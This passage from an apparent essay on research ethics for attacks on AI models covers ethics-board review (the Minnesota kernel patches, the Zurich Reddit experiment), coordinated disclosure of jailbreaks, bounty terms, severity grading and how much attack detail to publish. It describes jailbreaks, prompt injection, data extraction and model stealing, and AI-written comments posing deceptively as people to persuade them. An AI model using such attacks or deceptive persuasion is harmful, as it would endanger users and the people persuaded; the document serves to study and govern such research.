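The dispute became public the following April, when the same group sent the maintainers new patches from an unrelated project. The patches were poor but submitted in good faith. The maintainers, who now distrusted the group, banned the entire university from contributing to the kernel, and on 21 April the department announced in its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) that it had suspended the research. Kernel developers re-reviewed the university's earlier contributions, including 190 patches that the researchers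 insisted had nothing to do with the study. This harmed the people the board had decided were not subjects by taking up their time. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers credited with helping in the re-review.

The Linux Foundation sent the University of Minnesota a list of demands, including that future board reviews of experiments on people normally ensure those people's consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Some of the anger at the university was unfair. The developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out on the kernel mailing list that nobody at Minnesota had deceived anyone in 2021, although a message of 29 April still described the university's patches as bad-faith tests. He asked whether the kernel community owed an apology too.

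Meanwhile, the full programme committee of IEEE S&P reopened the case. It found that the authors had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment, and that the paper described the patches ambiguously and in places misleadingly. It also concluded that the study had violated the Menlo Report's principles, because the researchers had overridden the autonomy of people affected by their work and could have learned as much or more from a simulated project with far less risk. The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper. For the following year, the conference set up its own ethics committee, which would also examine papers that a university board had already cleared.

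The board may have misapplied its own rule, since the maintainers are better seen as human subjects, although the programme committee never agreed on this. The researchers had corresponded with living people under false names to see how they would respond, which fits the definition of interaction well. Their later conduct also supports this reading. In their open letter, they withheld the flawed patches until the maintainers who had replied to them consented, because releasing the patches would reveal who those maintainers were. The argument against is that the researchers wanted information about a process for checking patches, rather than about the people who did the checking. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* reports that the board kept to the usual view that computer science experiments fall outside its remit. It is hard to know whether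 the board would have considered the maintainers subjects if it had received a full description.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee before starting an experiment in persuasion. The experiment was not an attack on a model, but it shows what can happen when a board sees the danger in advance.

From late 2024 into early 2025, the team posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as ordinary users, with invented identities that included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a model to guess the target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, then tailored the argument to those traits. The forum's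 rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and told their users on 26 April 2025.

The university then said that the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed a project of four studies, including this one, in spring 2024. The committee told the researchers that the Reddit study was exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow the last two recommendations. The moderators also said that the team had switched from general, values-based arguments to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

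The moderators complained and asked the university to prevent publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first declined to block the paper, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief lawyer condemned the experiment and said the company would make formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on them.

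Under the US definitions, the Zurich study would clearly have been human-subjects research, since the team communicated with people and measured whether they changed their minds. An American board could have refused approval. The Common Rule also requires boards to have procedures for making researchers report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, unless a subject is in immediate danger. A board can suspend a study that ignores its conditions. The Zurich committee identified the main problems a year before the public did, but it had no power to insist on changes. Minnesota's board had that power but concluded that it did not apply.

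### When red-teaming does involve human subjects

Some attack research plainly belongs before a board, and the same definitions pick it out, sometimes in odd places.

Paid testers, such as the two assistants who grade answers in the invented jailbreak study, are the least obvious case. If the paper reports only how often each model failed, the information is about models, and the assistants are staff. If the team also analyses how graders of different backgrounds disagree, or how reading the answers affects their mood, the assistants become subjects and the board will want to see a consent form, even though the assistants read the same text in both cases. SACHRP lists research staff among the people a study can put at risk, and advises boards to involve whichever part of the institution handles such risks. In practice, a distressed grader may depend more on the employer than on the IRB for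 help.

The second half of the definition covers real users' conversations. A team that obtains chat logs in which named people discuss their health or marriages is using identifiable private information, even if it never contacts anyone. The study can be exempt if the researchers record the data so that users can't readily be identified, and don't contact users or try to re-identify them. Chat logs are hard to record this way because people often mention their employer, town and children in passing.

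Data extraction attacks are even harder to classify. Suppose an attack makes a model reproduce a stranger's home address. If the address came from a private document, the researcher has obtained identifiable private information, and a board should probably have been involved before the attack began. If it came from a public web page, the study may be exempt or not count as human subjects research at all. The researcher often can't tell which until the attack has worked. Asking the board beforehand is safer, although a board used to reviewing surveys and blood samples may struggle with the question.

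The clearest case is a study of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Typically one group of volunteers attempts part of a task with the model and another group without it, and the researchers compare the results. The volunteers are subjects because the researchers interact with them and measure their performance. A board can ask whether they understood what they agreed to, whether the material might disturb them, and whether anyone could later connect them with a test about weapons. But the clause on long-range effects gives the board a reason not to consider whether publishing the results would show a criminal which model to use. Even for the most dangerous study of this kind, the board may therefore review the consent form carefully without reviewing the publication plan.

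### Proposed repairs

Changing the definition of a human subject would be a large undertaking for a small field. A less drastic option is to use the existing rule, which lets the head of a federal department require research that the department funds or regulates to comply with some or all of the policy, even if the policy would not otherwise apply. A funder could use this power to send attack studies to boards. But unless it also changed the approval criteria, the boards would still be looking for risks to human subjects in studies that have no human subjects.

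Ethics boards would also lack expertise. They can invite specialists to advise, but the specialists have no vote. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that boards may decline to review vulnerability disclosures.

In 2023 Reidsma and colleagues proposed giving boards a questionnaire. Hantke and colleagues describe it as a guideline for coordinated disclosure, written as self-assessment questions that boards could adopt directly. Researchers would have to consider how attackers might use a flaw after publication, what unintended harm the work could do, and whether to do the work at all. The questionnaire takes little effort to use, and it would help a board that doesn't know what to ask. If Minnesota's board had required the researchers to say whom they would deceive and who might receive a faulty patch, they would have found it harder to leave those details out.

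The weakness is that the researchers supply the answers, and a board that can't tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one can't easily judge whether an answer is good or just glib. Questions about disclosure also tend to assume that somebody can fix the flaw, so for attacks on open-weight models the board would need to ask what the team will do if nobody can.

Dirksen and colleagues (2024) address expertise and timing more directly by proposing federated review boards, which Hantke and colleagues present as a practical way to review studies early. The idea builds on preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they begin. A shared board could gather people who understand both AI security and research ethics, which few universities could do alone. American universities already share boards for ordinary human-subjects research. Since 2020, the Common Rule has generally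 required US institutions collaborating on a covered study to rely on a single IRB.

Delay would be a bigger problem for attack research than for most other work. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, from the 2021 NAACL language-technology conference, says that getting a protocol through an IRB can take several months. It still prefers ethics review at the design stage to a conference's last-minute decisions about finished studies. That is right for most studies, but a team that stumbles on a serious jailbreak, as the invented team did, needs an answer within days and should not have to wait for one before warning the developer. A shared board would need a fast track for discoveries that have already happened. It would also have to guard its files, because unpublished attacks awaiting review would be a valuable target for theft.

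Neither proposal automatically reaches people outside universities. An independent researcher can fill in the questionnaire, but nobody is obliged to read it. A federated board could accept outside applications if somebody paid for the reviewers' time, and this may be its strongest advantage over the present system. An independent researcher would still be free to ignore the board's advice, as the Zurich team was. Universities and funders can put more pressure on their own researchers by making funding conditional on review, as Stanford does with its Ethics and Society Review, but they can't put the same pressure on independent researchers.

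The most workable arrangement is probably a short questionnaire for every attack study, with a shared board reviewing the few whose answers are alarming, such as those involving weapons advice or models that nobody can patch. Ethics review of most jailbreak papers would then take an afternoon rather than an academic term.

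## Reporting an attack to the developer before publishing it

The team with the invented jailbreak still has to warn four developers, whatever an ethics board decides. Software security settled on a standard procedure for such warnings after years of argument, and most advice to AI researchers adapts it. The procedure works best when the developer wants the report and can fix the flaw, but a researcher reporting a jailbreak can't count on either.

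### How software security handles a report

Coordinated disclosure usually follows five steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the software, enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within days, and checks that the flaw is real.
3. An embargo begins. Both sides keep the flaw secret, except from people who need to help with the fix.
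4. The vendor writes a fix and distributes it.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and credits the researcher. The researcher can then publish too.

A flaw in shared code may affect dozens of vendors, all of whom need to be told. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that CERT/CC takes reports, brokers fixes among the affected vendors and arranges embargoes that end in a public advisory. Because no single vendor controls the finding, none can suppress it permanently.

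Researchers and vendors argued for years over whether to have embargoes. Supporters of full disclosure published every detail at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Their best argument was that a vendor facing no publicity can postpone a repair indefinitely, while criminals who have also found the flaw keep using it against customers who don't know they are exposed. Supporters of secrecy answered that few criminals can find a serious flaw but many can copy a published one, and that even a diligent vendor needs time to write a fix and persuade people to install it.

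The compromise was a deadline, which gives the vendor time for a repair but doesn't let it delay publication further by doing nothing. The best-known limit is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero team adopted in 2014. *Ethics and Etiquette*, a set of rules for authors at the conference Financial Cryptography and Data Security 2026, treats 45 to 90 days as normal and reserves longer embargoes for exceptional cases. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details of the more serious ones after 30 days and of the rest after 45. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set its limit at 60 days in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows a longer wait only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

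### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software vendor can usually find and replace the faulty code, then check that the attack no longer works. A model's parameters contain no faulty line to replace, so the developer can instead retrain the model to refuse such requests or adjust a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. Either repair may block the reported jailbreak but miss a reworded version.

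A successful software patch normally stops an attack completely, but even a good fix for an AI model can let some attempts through. After the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers should do worse, because developers watch for repeated attempts and close accounts.

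Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones, and it widened this "safety margin" for Fable 5. A fix that makes the classifier stricter therefore also blocks some requests from honest security professionals because they look suspicious.

A jailbreak can also work on several developers' models, as the one in the invented example does. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the weakness. If the team told only one developer, the other three would probably not learn of the jailbreak until the paper appeared.

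The fourth step never finishes for an open-weight model, so the team can't wait for a complete fix before publishing in full. Transluce reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, particularly when nobody can patch the system.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) concluded in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own reporting process. Transluce has since written such a process for its own staff. It treats universal jailbreaks much like ordinary security flaws, along with weaknesses that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so developers normally hear about them first. Disclosure of most other bad behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, is decided case by case. Publicizing such behaviour may help customers choose a safer product without giving attackers anything useful, in which case an embargo would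 protect only the developer's reputation.

### Whether developers can fix jailbreaks quickly

Transluce's definition of a security flaw requires that a specific, feasible fix exists. Google disputes that jailbreaks generally meet that condition. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI has likewise said that problems with model behaviour are unsuited to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because it cannot fix such problems directly.

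The point about sessions is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because if a model explains how to make a weapon, the people at risk are outside the session.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The Fable 5 case supports them, since Anthropic had the model back in service with the new classifier by 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after withdrawing it. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry because its main product was offline, and the repair targeted a single technique.

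Google is probably right that no developer will soon make its models impossible to jailbreak, but that is a poor reason to refuse reports of particular jailbreaks. Software companies have never eliminated security bugs either, but they still want to hear about each one.

Google's argument is stronger against a fixed deadline. If a fix requires new research, it may not be ready within 90 days, and the researcher must then either extend the embargo or publish while the jailbreak still works. Publishing a less detailed account on time is usually better than waiting indefinitely, because customers and governments learn of the weakness and the developer cannot delay publication by working slowly.

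### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Jailbreaks have no agreed severity scale like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software vendors commonly use to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports against private criteria, so a finding that one company ranks among the most serious may barely interest another. Developers also have a reason to rate findings low, because they want to advertise that their models withstood testing. Even FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several developers, finds that they dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs.

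In summer 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partner companies. The scale runs from 0, for findings of no practical consequence, to 4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things:

- Capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
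- Breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall.

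Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure danger, and it means a grade can go out of date.

The discoverability score is zero for a technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, and the maximum for a public one. A jailbreak could therefore move up a level on the day its finder publishes it. A developer that used the grade to decide how quickly to act would give a jailbreak reported confidentially lower priority than an identical one posted on X. Developers could avoid this by also grading the jailbreak as if it had leaked.

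The draft covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic itself still assesses the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria for other dangers too, and an independent expert to hear appeals.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak in 2026

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was starting to test one, by invitation only, with the bug bounty company HackerOne. Researchers now have more options, but these depend heavily on the developer and the type of harm.

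| Channel | What it takes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Application and non-disclosure agreement; $50,000 reward |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other flaws in agents; no jailbreaks | Public programme; an injection must work at least half the time |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance and non-disclosure agreement |
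| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no payment and no non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's email address for model safety | Any jailbreak | Enough detail to reproduce it |
| Google's feedback tools | Individual bad responses | No way to describe a method or track a report |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Model issues, which its bounty excludes | No assurance of a reply |
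| Meta's vulnerability programme | Traditional security flaws; no jailbreaks | Not applicable |

The rewards have risen quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt answered all five of its biosafety questions. By July, OpenAI (2026) had doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, with GPT-5.6 as its main target. Ordinary security research can still pay more. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised the top payout in its bug bounty to $172,000 with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings.

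Researchers object more to the secrecy than to the pay. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 programme covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent. These agreements can last indefinitely, unlike an embargo with a set end date. They also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

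HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* let a company turn off disclosure for its whole programme. Researchers then may not publish anything about any report, including one the company rejected. If the company ignores a request to publish, that counts as a refusal. By contrast, a researcher who reported a software flaw under a 90-day deadline would publish it even if the vendor ignored the report.

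Developers have good reason to keep some of this material secret, since a prompt that yields weapons advice may still work on another model after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and their proposal would protect nearly everything an attacker could use. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and report it to governments and other affected developers at any time.

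Anthropic's cyber programme already comes close to this. Researchers may tell other developers and may publish once they have agreed the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic adopted these terms under public pressure, because it needed to show that it took cyber jailbreaks seriously after the government intervened. They see no sign that cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous than those kept secret under its other programme.

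They go slightly too far in saying that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them. But an address is only useful if someone reads the messages. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

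Fear of lawsuits may explain why some developers don't answer reports. A company that acknowledges a dangerous flaw creates a record that an injured person could later use to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this motive but don't show that it caused any particular report to go unanswered. Reports would also go unanswered if the safety team were overworked.

### What 264 companies accept

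The companies in the table are the best-known developers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked at the wider industry in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for USENIX Security 2026. They took 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market analyst Gartner, then searched websites, bug bounty platforms and security contact files for each company's disclosure policy and found 168. They divided the relevant text from the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

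Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any security flaw, 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without payment, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws, though 48% of the companies that make models did.

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
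|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on so few policies that two or three changes of policy would alter them substantially. The 27% for jailbreaking, for example, means three of the eleven policies that mentioned it, and the other companies said nothing either way. The pattern still makes sense, because model extraction threatens the company's intellectual property and prompt injection threatens its customers, while the harm from a jailbreak mostly falls on people who have no contract with the company.

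Companies that excluded AI flaws most often said that they saw no measurable security impact, or that the model was behaving as expected. Others objected that the results were hard to reproduce. This objection has some merit, because a model can refuse a request and then answer it on the next attempt. OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injection is a better response than exclusion, because researchers then know how reliable an attack has to be.

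Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive because these explained how to report AI flaws, though some offered only a separate, unpaid channel for doing so. Another 115 were silent on the subject, and 103 were restrictive, nearly all because they had no reporting channel at all. A silent company may still accept such reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy never mentions AI.

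The study measured companies' written policies, which may differ from how they treat reports. It could not cover the terms of private programmes, and its data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest programmes began. Those programmes have helped people who attack the leading models, but not someone who breaks a small company's chatbot and can't tell whose model it runs on. Piao and colleagues suggest that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer so researchers can report directly.

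### Legal risk and safe harbour

A researcher who reports a jailbreak admits to breaking the developer's terms of use. The developer could sue or, much more easily, close the researcher's account, which may end the project. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to do either to people who test in good faith.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make one commitment to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and another to protect their accounts from suspension. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel summarise a follow-up paper published that year by 34 authors, including lawyers and security specialists. Its proposals include a standard report form, legal wording that developers could copy, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company. Longpre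 and Appel argue that without legal and account protections, many researchers report nothing or tell only one of the affected developers.

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the company policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that didn't. These clauses often don't clearly cover jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bug bounty policy, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. The promise does not mention account bans. The same policy also excludes jailbreaks from the programme, so a researcher who emails one to the company can't be sure that the promise applies.

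US law has helped researchers only a little. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy defines such research as work on security flaws, which may not include getting a model to write something harmful. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the platforms' own control of access. If that is right, company promises about researchers' accounts would make more difference than a change to copyright law.

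Transluce uses its disclosure policy to push developers to improve their terms for researchers. It may give no advance warning to developers that offer no safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. But publishing without warning would also expose the developer's users, who had no say in those terms. A better policy would be to warn the developer anyway and report publicly that it offers researchers no protection.

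### One report for several developers

A survey by Longpre and colleagues shows why researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several developers' models may give up after the first report. Across the 12 reporting systems they compared, the number of pieces of information requested ranged from 7 to 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about whether the researcher had published the flaw or was about to, though recipients consider this vital for deciding what to fix first.

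FLARE-AI is a free online form that the team built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher can use it to send one report to several places. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the researcher answers yes to the third question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even sending such evidence may be illegal. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30 fields. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report, which the researcher can also download and send by hand.

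Researchers can report an attack to CERT/CC. Its specialists review the report and, where it seems warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities, which would bring jailbreaks into a system that software vendors already know.

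Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026, and that it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker fixes. Sending a report widely is also risky, because any recipient can leak a working jailbreak. The software suggests incident databases as recipients alongside developers, which is appropriate for reports about a biased hiring tool but could be disastrous for a universal jailbreak. A researcher with a dangerous finding should check the suggested recipients and send the details only to those who can fix the problem or coordinate a fix.

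Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to deliver reports, vet researchers, grade their findings, set a common embargo and pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models. This may be its most valuable function, because developers currently face no public consequences for being slow. But a clearing house with no legal powers would depend on companies agreeing to have their delays published.

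### Whether an embargo still buys time

In April 2026, maintainers of open-source software began arguing about embargoes. Jeremy Stanley wrote on the oss-sec mailing list, under the title *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that his projects faced a seemingly endless flood of reports from people using AI to look for flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that AI services might train on users' questions about a secret flaw and later reveal it to others. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three major programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree.

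Greg Dahlman disagreed with Stanley. He pointed out that the mailing lists where these projects share unpublished flaws allow an embargo of at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. He also thought the cost of the search mattered, because a flaw found with a small model on a home computer is easy to find again, while one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing may stay secret for a while. AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them, he argued, so dropping the embargo would turn every report into an emergency for people who are already overwhelmed. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, also described a growing workload at every stage from checking reports to fixing flaws.

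Dahlman's point about cost applies well to jailbreaks. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping any one of those jailbreaks secret for 90 days would protect very little. Jailbreaks of the two strongest models are far more expensive to find, so an embargo on one would probably keep it from many would-be attackers.

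Closed models differ from open-source software in two ways that make embargoes more useful. Attackers can search open-source code for flaws on their own computers, but to find jailbreaks in a closed model they have to query the developer's service, where the developer can notice them and block their accounts. Ending the embargo is also less dangerous. When an open-source project releases a fix, attackers can read the changed code, work out the flaw and attack everyone who has not yet updated. The developer of a closed model can fix it for all customers at once without revealing what it changed.

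Attackers can search for attacks on an open-weight model in private for as long as they like, and an embargo does little more than give hosting companies a few weeks to add filters. Stanley's argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models. But dropping the embargo would help defenders less than it does in open-source software, where outsiders who read about a flaw can help write the patch.

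The invented team found its jailbreak while experimenting on its own computers, so other people may well find it too. That favours a short embargo. The team could give all four developers 60 days, or less if attackers began using the jailbreak. It should refuse any bounty whose terms would stop it telling the other three developers.

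## Deciding how much of an attack to publish

An embargo only determines when a team publishes an attack. To decide how much of it to publish, the team still has to estimate whether each additional detail would help defenders more than attackers.

### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it enables. How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, and also on whether they could use it. An intelligence agency may already have the method, and a petty criminal may not understand it. Publication makes the most difference to people in between, who could not have found the method but can apply it. This group grows as papers include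 more detail, because an abstract idea helps only specialists, while finished code helps anyone who can install it.

Publishing an attack helps defenders more when many people will work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it is easy to get everyone to adopt it. Ordinary software does well on all three, because the vendor employs people to write patches, a patch normally removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Security researchers therefore had good reason to favour openness, and AI researchers followed them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this openness would transfer to AI, because AI research can help people attack things that nobody can patch. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, gives the example of realistic fake video. Such video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so a researcher has no vendor to notify.

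That argument dates from before ChatGPT, when debate about misuse centred on fake video and automated propaganda. An attack on a chatbot is more like a software flaw, since the chatbot's developer can change it. But later attack papers suggest that the resemblance is limited. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated jailbreaks automatically and doubted that developers could ever fully fix the problem. Researchers had already tried for about ten years to solve a similar problem in image recognition, without success.

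*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post by the team that carried out the attack, explains part of the difficulty by distinguishing an exploit, which is one particular way to attack a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could easily block the team's exploit with a filter, but this wouldn't fix the vulnerability, because the model would still have memorised some of its training data.

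Both sides of the debate can use the distinction between a vulnerability and its exploit. If a vulnerability will take years of research to fix, more researchers need to know about it, which favours publishing. But they mainly need to understand the vulnerability, and a paper can often explain that at length while saying little about the exploit, which is what a criminal mainly needs.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another research group would publish the attack anyway. They count independent discovery only when it happens outside the scientific community. A publication norm is meant to guide every group in the field, so if each group assumes the others will publish, they will all publish an attack they might all have preferred to hold back.

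### A calculation with invented numbers

The argument reduces to a subtraction. Take the harm that better defences prevent, then subtract the harm done by attackers who would not have found the method themselves. If each additional attacker causes one incident:

Net benefit = P − A × (1 − r)

P is the number of incidents defenders prevent because of the paper, A is the number of attackers who can use what it releases, and r is the share of those attackers who would have found the method anyway.

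Suppose a team has jailbroken a closed model. The developer has blocked the team's prompts, but variations on them still work. The figures below are invented, including the assumption that 20% of attackers would have found the method anyway.

| What the paper releases | Incidents prevented | Attackers able to use it | Incidents added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning and the general class | 30 | 20 | 16 | +14 |
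| The method | 80 | 60 | 48 | +32 |
| The method, code and prompts | 90 | 200 | 160 | −70 |

Describing the method helps defenders far more than a warning does, because they can use the description to build tests. Publishing the code as well helps them only a little more, since professionals can write their own, but it makes the attack available to many attackers who couldn't. Based on these figures, the team should publish the method and withhold the code.

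The next table changes two of the assumptions. In the rediscovery columns, 95% of attackers would soon have found the method anyway. In the open-weight columns, the numbers of incidents prevented fall to 20, 30 and 30, because the main defence is filtering by hosting companies, and a warning alone prompts many of them to add it.

| What the paper releases | Closed, little rediscovery | Closed, rediscovery | Open-weight, little rediscovery | Open-weight, rediscovery |
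|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning and the general class | +14 | +29 | +4 | +19 |
| The method | +32 | +77 | −18 | +27 |
| The method, code and prompts | −70 | +80 | −130 | +20 |

For the closed model, full release is the best choice only once about 93% of attackers would have found the method anyway. Full release beats silence from 55%, so a team that considers only those two options may release everything when releasing the method alone would be better. The claim that attackers would find the method anyway is therefore a much better argument for describing it than for releasing code.

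Timing also matters, so r should count only the attackers who would find the method themselves before defences are ready. If attackers would need two years to find it, publishing today gives them two years of use they would not otherwise have had.

For the open-weight model, the team should publish only a warning unless rediscovery is likely. However, skilled attackers who could retrain the model to drop its safeguards strengthen the case for publishing more. The team should count them in r even if they would never have found the method, because they don't need it.

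Nobody can measure r or A precisely. The formula also gives all incidents equal weight, though one mass-casualty attack would outweigh any number of phishing emails, and publishing the full details of a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear would do almost no harm. The calculation is still worth doing because a team that does it has to justify each extra level of detail against the level below it.

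### Four release decisions

Three older papers set the pattern for disclosing attacks on language models. The first was by Zou and colleagues. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported extracting training data from ChatGPT. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reported recovering a small part of several commercial models, in some cases for less than $20.

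| Paper | Whom the team told | Time to respond | What it released or withheld | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | A few days | Released the method and code; withheld some working prompts | Similar techniques were public, and a determined team would find this one |
| Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI and the makers of the other models studied | 90 days for OpenAI | Released the method and 100 long extracts | The attack worked on only one commercial model, and the team thought publication was now safe |
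| Carlini and colleagues | Every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others | Long enough for OpenAI and Google to add defences | Released the method; deleted all data from the attack | The theft of any part of a commercial model was a surprise, and later attacks might take more |

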